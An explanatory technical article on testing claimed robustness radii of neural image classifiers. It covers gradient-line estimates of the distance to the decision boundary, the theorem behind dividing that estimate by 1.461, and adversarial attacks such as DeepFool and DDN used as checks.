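# Testing a claimed robustness radius with attacks kept below the estimated distance to the decision boundary

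## Boundary distance, robustness radius and the idea of the test

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed number of classes. An image classifier, for example, takes the pixel values of a photograph and returns a label such as "dog" or "stop sign". Most modern image classifiers are neural networks, and researchers have known for more than a decade that a very small change to an input, often too small for a person to notice, can change a network's label. These changes are called adversarial perturbations. A robustness guarantee for an input is a claim that no perturbation smaller than a stated radius changes the label on that input. Some guarantees have a complete proof. Others need to be tested because they rest on an estimate, or on a theorem whose conditions nobody can check for the network in question.

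Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a guarantee of this less certain kind. They tested it by attacking each input with perturbations smaller than its claimed robustness radius. The four researchers, at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa, first released the work as a preprint in January 2022. Their test uses only a few ideas from geometry.

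### The distance to the decision boundary

A neural classifier computes one score per class for an input x and predicts the class k(x) with the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest scores tie. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) writes the boundary between classes i and j as the set where fᵢ(x) = fⱼ(x), with fᵢ the score of class i. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) keeps only the part of this set where no third class scores higher, since a tie for second place does not affect the predicted class. With two classes, the sign of a single score f(x) gives the class, and the boundary is the set where f(x) = 0.

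A perturbation δ is a list of changes, one for each coordinate of the input, and its size depends on the norm. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the maximum norm is the largest absolute change. In a greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, brightening all 784 pixels by 0.01 gives a perturbation of size 0.01 in the maximum norm and 0.28 in the Euclidean norm. Brightening one pixel by 0.28 gives a perturbation of size 0.28 in both norms. A radius is therefore meaningful only with a specified norm, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, includes both norm and radius in the robustness specification. Distances here are Euclidean unless another norm is named.

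The boundary distance of x is the length of the smallest perturbation that changes the answer:

d(x) = min ‖δ‖ subject to k(x + δ) ≠ k(x).

Brau and colleagues count a tie as a changed answer, which puts the solution exactly on the boundary. If the smallest perturbation that changes the answer ended beyond the boundary, then by continuity the straight path to it would have crossed the boundary earlier, and the crossing point would be a shorter solution. They also drop the requirement that a perturbed image have valid pixel values. This cannot increase the minimum, so a radius that is safe without the requirement is also safe for valid images.

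For a linear classifier, f(x) = w·x + b, the shortest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary can be calculated exactly. Because the boundary is flat, this perturbation runs along w and has length |f(x)|/‖w‖, as *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) shows. With w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 4), the score is 20 and ‖w‖ is 5, so the distance is 4. The perturbation is (−2.4, −3.2), which leads to the point (0.6, 0.8), where the score is zero. A neural network's boundary is generally curved, so the score and gradient at x no longer determine the direction or length of the shortest perturbation.

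### One input and a whole test set

A claimed radius r for an input x is correct if r is no larger than d(x). This claim concerns a single input, unlike the figures that most papers on robustness report. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) distinguishes the minimum adversarial distortion of an input, which is d(x) in a chosen norm, from adversarial test accuracy, which is the share of a test set on which no perturbation within a common bound causes a misclassification. The paper determines this accuracy exactly for one classifier trained on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. It reports an adversarial example for 4.38% of the images and proves robustness for all the others.

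Another common summary is the average distance. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) calls the mean of d(x) over the data "class stability". This mean can be large even when the claimed radius is false at some inputs. If d(x) is 0.1 at one input and 1.9 at another, the mean is 1.0, but a claimed radius of 0.5 is false at the first input. For the same reason, high adversarial test accuracy at one common radius is weak evidence that the radii a method assigns to individual inputs are correct.

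### Attacks bound the distance from above, proofs from below

Although nobody knows d(x) exactly for most inputs to a large network, two kinds of evidence constrain it.

A successful attack gives an upper bound on d(x), the distance from the input x to the decision boundary. If a perturbation of length 0.42 changes the network's answer, the smallest perturbation that does so has length at most 0.42. Anyone can check this by running the network on the perturbed input, however the perturbation was found. Paiton and colleagues measure boundaries this way, as does *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026). This measurement can overestimate the distance but never underestimate it. The same is true of the reference distance, which is the length of the smallest successful perturbation found by several compute-intensive attacks and is used in place of the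 unknown d(x).

A proof gives a lower bound on d(x). One of the simplest proofs assumes that the score f changes by at most L per unit of distance. An input then has to move at least |f(x)|/L before its score reaches zero, so if the score is 6 and L = 20, d(x) is at least 0.3. The bound may be far below d(x), because L has to cover the steepest slope anywhere, including far from x. A claimed radius that has been proved under stated assumptions is called a certified radius.

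A failed attack gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary, because there may be no perturbation of that size that changes the answer, or the search may have missed one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, concede that one can never be certain an attack has found the worst case. Tjeng and colleagues recall several defences that looked successful when published but were later broken by a new class of attacks.

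A verifier can narrow the gap between the two bounds. It is a program that either proves that no perturbation within a given radius changes the answer or returns one that does. Suppose an attack has found a perturbation of size 0.042 in the maximum norm, so the boundary distance is between 0 and 0.042. The verifier is run at the midpoint, 0.021, and returns a proof, which raises the lower bound to 0.021. Further proofs at about 0.032 and 0.037 raise it again. At about 0.039 the verifier returns a counterexample, which lowers the upper bound. The boundary distance is now known to be between 0.037 and 0.039. A claimed radius of 0.030 is therefore correct, while the original attack had already shown that a claim of 0.050 is false. Settling a claim of 0.038 would require running the verifier again.

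The example is invented, but its scale comes from *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017), which reports this kind of search on a small MNIST network. Each search looked for the smallest change that would produce one particular wrong label, and 38 of the 90 finished. In those 38, the perturbations found by a strong attack averaged 0.042, and the provably smallest ones averaged 0.038. The averages were close, but in many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% below the attack's best perturbation, because gradient descent had settled in a local minimum. If the attack had been limited to a size between the two, an adversarial example would have existed within that limit, but the attack might well have missed it.

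### Why exact distances are hard, and what attacks do instead

That network had fewer than 100 hidden neurons. Exact methods are hard to scale to larger networks because of the ReLU, the standard building block, which passes on a positive value unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Each ReLU is therefore either on or off. For any fixed on/off pattern, the network is linear and the distance is easy to compute, but 100 ReLUs allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, about 10³⁰. Deciding whether an answer-changing perturbation exists within a given radius is NP-complete for such networks, so no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in worst-case running time.

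The worst case does not always arise. Tjeng and colleagues verified properties of networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, partly because many of the units could not switch on or off within the small region they examined. Finding the distance requires a series of such verifications, which can still take too long on modest networks. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) tried to find the radius to within 0.001 for 1,000 MNIST images. Within the time limit, their baseline verifier finished 160 images and their improved version finished 185.

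An attack avoids this computation by searching without a guarantee of completeness. Most attacks use the gradient of the network's loss. The loss is a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label, and the gradient is the direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss fastest. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two search problems. In one, the attacker tries to do as much damage as possible within an attack budget ε, the largest perturbation allowed. In the other, the attacker looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's prediction, which is the minimisation problem that defines d(x).

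Two of the attacks in the test by Brau and colleagues address the fixed-budget problem:

- The fast gradient method spends the whole budget on a single step along the gradient. The original version, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), uses only the sign of each gradient coordinate, which suits the maximum norm; the Euclidean version rescales the gradient to length ε. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that the design goal was speed and not a minimal perturbation.
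- Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and, whenever one leaves the permitted ball around x, moves the point back into the ball.

The other two look for a short perturbation:

- DeepFool replaces the curved boundary with a flat approximation at the current point, jumps to it with the linear formula above, and repeats until the answer changes. Nothing guarantees that it crosses at the nearest place.
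- Decoupled direction and norm (DDN) keeps the perturbed point on a sphere around x, adjusts its direction with the gradient, and shrinks the sphere after a success or enlarges it after a failure.

### The test in four steps

Brau and colleagues combine an estimate of the distance with these attacks. For each input x, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Estimate the distance. Compute the gradient of the classifier's score at x, move in a straight line along the direction in which it points to the boundary, and record the distance to the first crossing. This is the gradient-line distance t(x).
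2. Take a fraction of it. Divide t(x) by a constant ρ greater than 1, the divisor. The result, t(x)/ρ, is the claimed radius. The main experiment uses ρ* ≈ 1.461, so the claimed radius is about 68% of the gradient-line distance.
3. Attack within it. Set the attack budget ε to t(x)/ρ and search for a perturbation below that size that changes the answer.
4. Count the successes. The attack success rate is the share of tested inputs on which an attack changes the answer within its budget.

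The second step is needed because t(x) is an upper bound on d(x). The point where the line meets the boundary satisfies the constraint of the minimisation problem, so t(x) can never be smaller than d(x). It is therefore too large to be a safe radius whenever the gradient points even slightly away from the shortest route to the boundary. Dividing by ρ is meant to give a lower bound instead. Brau and colleagues prove that it does for inputs close enough to the boundary, under assumptions about the smoothness of the classifier. How close the inputs must be depends on the network, and they could not compute this distance for theirs, so they estimated it from data. Because the region was only estimated, they tested the claimed radius with attacks, which almost never succeeded on inputs inside that region.

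Every successful attack in the fourth step exposes a violation, which is an input whose answer can be changed by a perturbation smaller than its claimed radius. Suppose t(x) is 0.73, so the claimed radius is 0.50. If the boundary is 0.60 away, the claim is correct and every attack within the budget must fail, however strong it is. If the boundary is 0.45 away, the claim is false because some perturbations of size between 0.45 and 0.50 change the answer, but the count in step four rises only if an attack finds one.

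## Estimating the boundary distance by searching along the gradient

The smallest perturbation that changes a network's answer could point in any direction, and the search space for a 28 × 28 pixel image has 784 dimensions. Brau and colleagues avoid most of this search by computing a gradient at x and measuring the distance to the boundary along the direction it gives.

### The search with two classes

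With two classes and a single score f(x), the search direction is

ν(x) = −sgn(f(x)) · ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖,

where ∇f(x) is the gradient of the score and sgn is its sign, +1 or −1. This vector has length 1 and points the way in which the score initially moves fastest towards zero. The gradient-line distance t(x) is the smallest positive t for which f(x + tν(x)) = 0. If g(t) stands for the score at distance t along the line, the task is to find the smallest positive root of g, a function of one variable.

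The shortest path from x to a smooth boundary meets it at a right angle, and the gradient at a boundary point is also perpendicular to the boundary. The best search direction is therefore the gradient at the point where the shortest path meets the boundary. That point is not known in advance, so the method uses the gradient at x instead. The two directions are nearly the same if x is close to the boundary, because the gradient changes little over a short distance. For a linear classifier they are identical, and t(x) equals d(x).

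An invented example shows how curvature can make the search overestimate the distance. Let the input have two coordinates, a and b, and let the score be f(a, b) = b − a², so that the boundary is a parabola. At an input (0, b) with b > 0, the gradient points straight up, so the search goes straight down and finds the boundary at distance b. This is the true distance for b up to 0.5. For larger b, the sides of the parabola are nearer than its lowest point, and the true distance is √(b − 0.25). At b = 1, the search returns 1, but the true distance is 0.87. At b = 2, it returns 2, but the true distance is 1.32, so the estimate is 51% too large.

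### Several classes: one search per rival, or one search in all

A classifier with C classes has C scores, and the current class l has C − 1 rivals. Brau and colleagues give two ways to reduce this to the two-class case.

The closest-boundary version treats each rival j separately, with the difference fₗ − fⱼ as the two-class score. It runs as follows:

1. Set the best distance so far to infinity.
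2. For a rival j, compute the gradient of fₗ − fⱼ at x and turn it into a direction of length 1 along which the difference falls.
3. Find the smallest distance tⱼ along that direction at which the two scores tie.
4. If tⱼ is below the best distance so far, keep it together with its direction.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every other rival, then return the best distance.

Splitting the problem this way adds no error, because d(x) is exactly the smallest of the distances to the separate boundaries. A perturbation that brings any rival level with class l counts as changing the answer, so d(x) cannot exceed any of those distances. Every perturbation that changes the answer must bring at least one rival level with class l, so d(x) cannot be smaller than the smallest of them. The only error comes from estimating each distance along the gradient line.

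The fast-outer-boundary version searches for a root of the margin L(x) = fₗ(x) − maxⱼ fⱼ(x), the lead of class l over the highest-scoring other class. The margin is positive where the network predicts l and negative where it predicts another class. This takes one gradient and one root search, however many classes there are, but the search direction depends on which class scores second at x, and a different class may have the nearest boundary. Suppose that class l leads class A by 2 points and class B by 3. The lead over A shrinks by 1 point per unit of distance in one direction, and the lead over B shrinks by 6 points per unit in a perpendicular direction. If all the scores are linear, A's boundary is 2 away and B's is 0.5 away. The closest-boundary version returns 0.5, but the fast version returns 2 because it searches toward the boundary with the runner-up, A.

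The fast version can also return the smaller of the two values, because a search towards one rival may cross the boundary of another. Another drawback of the margin is that its slope can change abruptly where the highest-scoring rival changes, whereas each difference fₗ − fⱼ is as smooth as the scores. This matters because the error theorem assumes a smooth score.

### Why the search can return a later crossing

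Both versions need a root-finding algorithm, and Brau and colleagues tried two. Bisection starts from an interval where g is positive at the near end and negative at the far end. It evaluates g at the midpoint, keeps the half in which the sign changes, and repeats. Fifteen halvings narrow an interval of length 2 to about 0.00006. Each halving needs only a forward pass, which computes the network's scores at one point. Computing a gradient also takes a backward pass, but bisection needs only one gradient per search, to set the direction.

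Bisection always converges to a crossing, but not necessarily the nearest one. Suppose the line leaves the region of class l at distance 0.3, re-enters it at 0.5 and leaves it again at 0.9. If the starting interval runs from 0 to 1.6, the midpoint is 0.8, where g is positive. Bisection then discards everything below 0.8 and converges to 0.9.

To make this less likely, Brau and colleagues first shorten the interval. They evaluate g at the far end b, then at b/2, b/4 and so on for a fixed number of halvings, and start bisection from the smallest of these distances where g is negative. In the example, the tested distances are 1.6, 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and so on. g is negative at 0.4 and positive at every smaller tested distance, so bisection starts on the interval from 0 to 0.4 and finds the crossing at 0.3.

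The rule fails when the line enters and leaves another class between two tested distances. If the first two crossings were at 0.25 and 0.35, then 0.4 and 0.2 would both give positive values, and the search would again end at 0.9. Because each tested distance is half the previous one, the search can miss a stretch of another class only if the stretch lies outside the tested range or if its far end is at most twice as far from x as its near end, which is quite possible.

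Newton's method follows the tangent of g to the point where the tangent reaches zero, and repeats from there. It usually needs only three or four steps, but each requires a gradient, and a shallow slope at x can send the first step past the nearest crossing. In the example with crossings at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, if the score starts at 1 and initially falls by 1 per unit of distance, the first step lands at distance 1, and the method may then converge to 0.9.

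A later crossing is still on a boundary between class l and a rival, so its distance is a valid upper bound on d(x). But the claimed radius grows in proportion to t(x), so using a later crossing always makes the claim less safe. A few such mistakes can go unnoticed in an average. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, the closest-boundary averages with bisection and with Newton's method differ by only 0.002. However, Brau and colleagues also searched a random 60% of the test images for inputs where t(x) exceeded 1.461 times the reference distance. The one nearest the boundary was at a distance of 0.13 with bisection and 0.00, to two decimals, with Newton's method. They attribute the less reliable results to Newton's method missing the smallest root, and they used bisection in the attack test.

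### Methods that compute new gradients on the way

The gradient-line search never corrects its direction, whereas DeepFool, decoupled direction and norm (DDN) and the iterative penalty method correct theirs by computing gradients at new points.

DeepFool is the most similar method. With two classes, its first step is the same as the first Newton step along the line, a move of length |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖ in the direction ν(x). DeepFool then computes a new gradient at the new point and may change direction. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compare it to Newton's method in several variables. They lengthen the final perturbation by 2% so that it ends beyond the boundary. From the input (0, 2) in the parabola example, the first step reaches the lowest point of the parabola, where DeepFool stops at the same distance of 2.

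Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, measured how far DeepFool's perturbations are from the shortest ones. On a CIFAR-10 network, most of them still changed the network's answer after shrinking to about 90% of their length, so they had gone well past the boundary. The shortest perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle, so the cosine between it and the gradient at its end should be 1. For DeepFool, the cosine was 0.14 on that type of network. Their attack alternates DeepFool with a step that turns the perturbation towards the gradient at the boundary. On a larger CIFAR-10 network, this reduced the median length from 0.26 to 0.09, with 25 gradient computations per image instead of 14. A right angle alone does not prove that a perturbation is the shortest, since the straight path down to the parabola also meets it at a right angle.

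DDN computes a new gradient each time it resizes its sphere around x. It continues after its first success and returns the shortest successful perturbation it found. Near the parabola, if the input were slightly to one side of the centre line, successive gradients could push the perturbed point sideways, towards the nearer part of the boundary.

The iterative penalty method minimises length and margin together:

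‖δ‖ + c · max(0, L(x + δ)).

The constant c sets how heavily the objective penalises leaving the answer unchanged. If c is too small, the best solution is to stay near x. If it is too large, the margin dominates and the perturbation may become longer than necessary. Rony and colleagues found that the best weight in a similar attack varied between MNIST images from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of 65,536, so a single value for the whole dataset would not work. Brau and colleagues search for c separately for each input, starting from the range 0 to 100 and halving it 12 times. For each value, they run up to 10,000 steps of Adam, a standard gradient-based optimiser, and stop when the margin is between −0.00005 and 0, so that the perturbation ends just across the boundary.

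*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* evaluated its attack using 20 values of c, with 10,000 steps for each. Even this much computation does not guarantee that the attack will find a short perturbation, or any perturbation that changes the network's answer. On an MNIST network trained to resist attacks, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report that this attack changed the answer for only 4.63% of the images, using 90,000 gradients per image. DDN changed it for 99.27%, using 1,000 gradients per image.

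### How the results become the reference distance

Brau and colleagues ran the iterative penalty method, DeepFool and DDN on each input and used the length of the shortest perturbation found as the reference distance. This distance is too large if all three methods missed a shorter perturbation.

In the January 2022 preprint, Brau and colleagues used only the penalty method. They later added the other two methods after finding that, for a few inputs, the penalty method gave a slightly longer distance than those two did. The averages differ little. On CIFAR-10, the average is 0.289 for the penalty method and 0.283 for the reference distance.

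### Average distances and their cost

The comparison in the accepted manuscript covers four networks, each trained on a different dataset: MNIST, CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (greyscale images of clothing in ten classes) and GTSRB (photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes). The averages include only inputs that the network classified correctly, for which the algorithms converged, and whose reference distance was below 2.0 (MNIST and GTSRB) or below 0.5 (Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). That left between 5,424 and 8,775 inputs per dataset.

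| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Network evaluations per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast outer boundary, bisection | 1.645 | 0.455 | 0.508 | 2.221 | 16–17 |
| Fast outer boundary, Newton | 1.641 | 0.442 | 0.496 | 2.169 | 3–4 |
| Closest boundary, bisection | 1.467 | 0.385 | 0.483 | 1.667 | 16–17 per class |
| Closest boundary, Newton | 1.466 | 0.385 | 0.481 | 1.668 | 3 per class |
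| DeepFool | 1.526 | 0.318 | 0.346 | 1.516 | 2–3 per class |
| DDN | 1.287 | 0.281 | 0.338 | 1.343 | 1,000 |
| Iterative penalty | 1.198 | 0.261 | 0.289 | 1.262 | 30,162–50,609 |
| Reference distance | 1.172 | 0.255 | 0.283 | 1.204 | all three attacks |

On CIFAR-10, closest boundary with bisection takes about 17 evaluations for each of nine rival classes, or about 150 in all, and only nine of them involve a gradient. The penalty method takes 50,609, about 330 times as many. Using fewer evaluations makes the estimate less accurate. The average gradient-line distance is 0.483, compared with a reference of 0.283, a ratio of 1.71. The ratio is 1.51 on Fashion-MNIST, 1.38 on GTSRB and 1.25 on MNIST. Searching each rival separately helps most on GTSRB, where it reduces the average distance from 2.221 to 1.667 but requires 42 searches per image.

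DeepFool needs only two or three evaluations per class, and its average estimated distance is lower than the new method's on every dataset except MNIST. Someone who only wanted a quick estimate would often do better with DeepFool. The advantage of the gradient-line search is its simplicity. Because the search direction is fixed at x, Brau and colleagues could prove a bound on the error for inputs near the boundary, and they knew of no such bound for an individual input with DeepFool.

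The cut-offs on the reference distance also favour the estimator, because they remove the inputs farthest from the boundary. The preprint mentions no cut-offs for its averages. In it, closest boundary with bisection averages 1.093 on CIFAR-10 and the penalty method averages 0.493, a ratio of 2.22, compared with 1.71 in the accepted manuscript. The added attacks explain little of this difference, because the ratio to the penalty method alone is 1.67 in the accepted manuscript. In the parabola example, too, the estimate is exact near the boundary and gets worse with distance.

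Even with the cut-offs, dividing by 1.461 lowers the average CIFAR-10 estimate from 0.483 to 0.331, which is still above the average reference distance of 0.283. At least some inputs must therefore have a claimed radius larger than a perturbation already known to change the answer. The same is true on Fashion-MNIST, where the average estimate after division is 0.264 and the average reference distance is 0.255.

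## Why dividing the estimate by a constant should give a safe radius

Those averages do not contradict the theorem behind the method, because the theorem covers only inputs close to the decision boundary. For those inputs, it limits how far the gradient-line distance can exceed the true distance.

### The theorem

Take a two-class classifier with a smooth score f, and choose an angle α between 0° and 45°. Brau and colleagues prove that there is then a distance σ > 0 such that every input x closer to the boundary than σ satisfies

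d(x) ≤ t(x) ≤ 2 cos α · d(x).

The divisor is ρ = 2 cos α, which falls from 2 to √2 ≈ 1.414 as α grows from 0° to 45°. The familiar inequality d(x) ≤ t(x) holds for every input. Dividing the new inequality, t(x) ≤ ρ d(x), by ρ gives t(x)/ρ ≤ d(x), so the claimed radius t(x)/ρ is correct. For example, if t(x) is 0.30 and ρ is 1.461, d(x) lies between 0.205 and 0.30.

The validity distance σ(ρ) depends on the classifier and on ρ but not on x, so the same value must hold along the whole boundary.

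### A limit on turning and a limit on bending

Let p be the boundary point nearest to x, and let r = d(x). The search follows the gradient at x instead of the gradient at p, so it starts in a slightly wrong direction and can travel farther than r before reaching the boundary. The boundary may also curve away from the search path. The proof bounds both effects.

The gradient of a smooth function changes continuously, and it is assumed to be nonzero near the boundary. So if x is close enough to p, the gradients at the two points differ in direction by less than α.

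The limit on bending concerns the boundary itself. A smooth boundary looks flat from close up. For any β between 0 and 1, if r is small enough, every boundary point within distance r of p lies within βr of the tangent plane at p.

Suppose the search line runs from x through the slab. The tangent plane at p is r from x, and the far face is βr beyond it, so the perpendicular distance from x to the far face is (1 + β)r. The line is tilted by less than α from the perpendicular, so its length up to that face is less than (1 + β)r / cos α. The score on the far face has the opposite sign from the score at x. Since the score is continuous, it must pass through zero between them, so the line crosses the boundary before it reaches the far face.

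The line must also reach the far face within distance r of p, because the slab confines the boundary only there. This holds if 1 + β ≤ 2 cos²α, or equivalently β ≤ cos 2α. Brau and colleagues set β equal to cos 2α, so the length limit becomes 2 cos²α · r / cos α = 2 cos α · r.

With ρ = 1.461, α is about 43.1° and β is about 0.067. If x is at height 1 above p, then in the worst case the line descends 1.067, to the far face of the slab, and moves 0.998 sideways. After travelling 1.461, it is exactly 1 from p, on the edge of the ball.

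A larger permitted angle gives a smaller divisor because α and β are linked. Allowing a line to be 43° off course requires an almost flat boundary, and a flat boundary shortens the worst case. The lower end of the range, √2, also comes from this link and not from the geometry. If β may be smaller than cos 2α, the same proof gives the divisor (1 + β)/cos α, which can be arbitrarily close to 1. For example, an angle of 10° and a β of 0.1 give 1.12. However, fewer inputs are then close enough to the boundary to qualify.

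### Where 1.461 comes from

The theorem guarantees that a validity distance exists but not that it is large. To get a size, Brau and colleagues use the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of f. Its norm is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change per unit of distance. Let Ω be a band around the boundary in which every point has a unique nearest boundary point and the gradient is never zero. Let m be the smallest length of the gradient in Ω and H the largest norm of the Hessian there. Then

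- the limit on turning holds up to a distance of at least ½(1 − cos α) · m/H;
- the limit on bending holds up to a distance of at least 2 cos 2α · m/H.

Both formulas apply only within Ω. The distances they give grow as the score gets closer to linear, and if the score is exactly linear, H is zero and the formulas set no limit. If the gradient nearly vanishes somewhere close to the boundary, m is small and so is the guaranteed distance.

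The theorem needs both limits, so the smaller of the two distances counts. As α grows, ½(1 − cos α) rises and 2 cos 2α falls, and the smaller one is largest where they are equal. Writing c for cos α, and using cos 2α = 2c² − 1,

½(1 − c) = 2(2c² − 1), or 8c² + c − 5 = 0.

The positive solution is c = (√161 − 1)/16 ≈ 0.7305. This gives ρ* = 2c ≈ 1.461 and a guaranteed validity distance of about 0.135 · m/H.

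So ρ* is the divisor for which these two formulas guarantee the widest band, but the inequality itself can hold more widely with a larger divisor. A larger divisor gives a smaller radius, so any input for which 1.461 is safe is also safe with 2. The formulas still give a validity distance of zero at ρ = 2, because at that value they require the gradient's direction to stay constant.

Sharper formulas would also change the optimal divisor, because 1.461 comes from the formulas used and not from any property of neural networks. The direction of the gradient cannot rotate by more than H/m radians per unit of distance, so the limit on turning holds up to a distance of α · m/H, with α in radians. At 43.1° this is 0.75 · m/H instead of 0.135 · m/H. Balancing the improved formula against 2 cos 2α gives a divisor of about 1.62 and a guaranteed distance of 0.63 · m/H, more than four times as large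 as before.

The formula for bending also needs a correction. In both the preprint and the accepted manuscript, Brau and colleagues take the largest Hessian norm only over points on the boundary. But their proof uses Taylor's theorem to compare two boundary points p and q, and the error term depends on the second derivatives along the straight segment between them, which generally leaves the boundary.

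A function of one variable shows that this matters. Let f(x) = −sin x for x between −1 and π + 1, and let f stay positive farther out. The boundary consists of the two points 0 and π. At both points the slope has size 1 and the second derivative is zero, so the formula as printed sets no limit on the distance. But if r is larger than π and close enough to it that βr < π, the limit on bending fails, because the point π is within distance r of 0 but outside the slab around 0, which extends only βr.

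Taking the Hessian over the band Ω fixes the formula, because every point on a short segment between two boundary points is close to the boundary. Brau and colleagues already use this larger Hessian norm when they derive ρ*, so the value 1.461 still holds. The proofs of both formulas also contain a step where the Euclidean norm is confused with the sum of the absolute changes. Redoing that step with the Euclidean norm gives the same constants.

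### A rule that does not need the true distance

The theorem has an awkward condition: it applies if d(x) < σ(ρ), but d(x) is the unknown. A short argument removes the difficulty. Either d(x) is at least σ(ρ), or it is smaller, in which case the theorem applies and d(x) is at least t(x)/ρ. Hence, for every input,

d(x) ≥ min( t(x)/ρ, σ(ρ) ).

The rule also covers an input whose gradient line never meets the boundary. The theorem guarantees a crossing for every input closer to the boundary than the validity distance σ(ρ), so an input without a crossing must be at least σ(ρ) away.

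Brau and colleagues restate the same result as a rule for deciding whether a classifier is robust at x within a given radius ε smaller than σ(ρ). The classifier is not robust if t(x) < ε and is robust if t(x) > ρε. The rule is inconclusive when t(x) is between ε and ρε.

Suppose that σ(ρ*) is 0.20. For an input with t(x) = 0.25, the theorem guarantees the full claimed radius t(x)/ρ*, which is 0.171. For an input with t(x) = 0.73, the claimed radius is 0.50, but the theorem guarantees only 0.20. The full claimed radius is guaranteed as long as t(x) is at most ρ*σ(ρ*), which is 0.292 here. Anyone who knows σ can check this condition without knowing d(x).

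The attack test does not cap the claimed radius at σ, so for inputs far from the boundary the claim goes beyond the theorem.

### Two points inside an ellipse

A classifier with two inputs shows both a success and a failure. Let the score at the point (x, y) be

f(x, y) = x²/4 + y² − 1.

The boundary is an ellipse that reaches 2 from the centre horizontally and 1 vertically. The score is negative inside and positive outside. The gradient is (x/2, 2y), and the Hessian has norm 2 everywhere.

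At (1.5, 0.4) the score is −0.2775 and the gradient is (0.75, 0.8), of length 1.097. At distance t along the gradient line, the score is −0.2775 + 1.097t + 0.649t², which reaches zero at the estimated distance, t ≈ 0.223. The nearest boundary point is about (1.627, 0.582), so the true distance is about 0.222 and the estimate is less than 1% too large. The gradients at the starting point and the nearest boundary point differ in direction by only 8°. Dividing the estimate by ρ* gives a safe radius of 0.153, well below the true distance.

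The point (0.5, 0.02) is close to the centre of the ellipse and just above its long axis. The gradient there is (0.25, 0.04), which points almost horizontally, towards the far tip. The score along this direction is −0.9371 + 0.253t + 0.269t², which reaches zero at t ≈ 1.455. The nearest boundary point is almost directly above the input, at about (0.662, 0.944), a distance of 0.938 away. The gradients at these two points differ in direction by 71°. Here t(x) is 1.55 times d(x), and dividing t(x) by ρ* gives a claimed radius of 0.996. This claim is false because some perturbations with lengths between 0.938 and 0.996 change the answer, although a single step of that size along the gradient would not change it.

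The failure does not contradict the theorem, because the point lies outside the validity distance. The Hessian formula gives a very small value for that distance. On the ellipse, the gradient is shortest at the tips (±2, 0), where its length is 1. The band Ω also includes points just inside the tips, where the gradient is a little shorter, so m/H is at most ½ and the guaranteed distance is at most 0.067. But t(x)/ρ* actually stays below d(x) up to a distance of about 0.9, roughly thirteen times as far.

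Much of that gap arises because the formula treats the whole boundary at once. It combines the shortest gradient, at the tips, with the gradient's fastest change, in the vertical direction. Along a search that starts near a tip and follows the long axis, the gradient is short but does not change that fast. A trained network leaves far more room for such mismatches, because one irregular spot on the boundary lowers σ for all inputs, even those far from it.

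### Other uses of the same information

If someone does have a bound on the Hessian, the gradient at x gives a safe radius with no search at all. Over a distance s, a score whose gradient at x has length ‖g‖ can move towards zero by at most ‖g‖s + Hs²/2. Setting this equal to |f(x)| and solving for s gives

s = ( √(‖g‖² + 2H|f(x)|) − ‖g‖ ) / H.

*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) derives this certified radius and a way to compute a bound on H layer by layer. The table also includes the simpler slope certificate |f(x)|/L, where L = 2 is the steepest slope inside the ellipse.

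| | (1.5, 0.4) | (0.5, 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| True distance d(x) | 0.222 | 0.938 |
| Gradient-line distance t(x) | 0.223 | 1.455 |
| Claimed radius t(x)/ρ* | 0.153 | 0.996 (false) |
| Smaller of t(x)/ρ* and σ, with σ = 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| Slope certificate \|f(x)\|/L | 0.139 | 0.469 |
| Gradient and Hessian certificate | 0.212 | 0.850 |

On the ellipse, the certificate from the gradient and the Hessian is much larger than the radius the theorem guarantees, and at (1.5, 0.4) it exceeds t(x)/ρ*. The certificate uses the gradient at the input, whereas σ depends on the smallest gradient norm anywhere near the boundary. Entesari and colleagues also reverse the inequality to get an upper bound on d(x). This bound is 0.396 at (1.5, 0.4), but the method gives no upper bound at (0.5, 0.02) because the score is too large relative to the gradient.

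The theorem's formulas give a value for σ only when a bound on the Hessian is known, and such a bound also allows a more direct certificate. The method is therefore attractive mainly when no bound is known. In that case, the theorem gives a reason to expect t(x)/ρ to be safe near the boundary, but it doesn't prove that t(x)/ρ is safe at a particular input.

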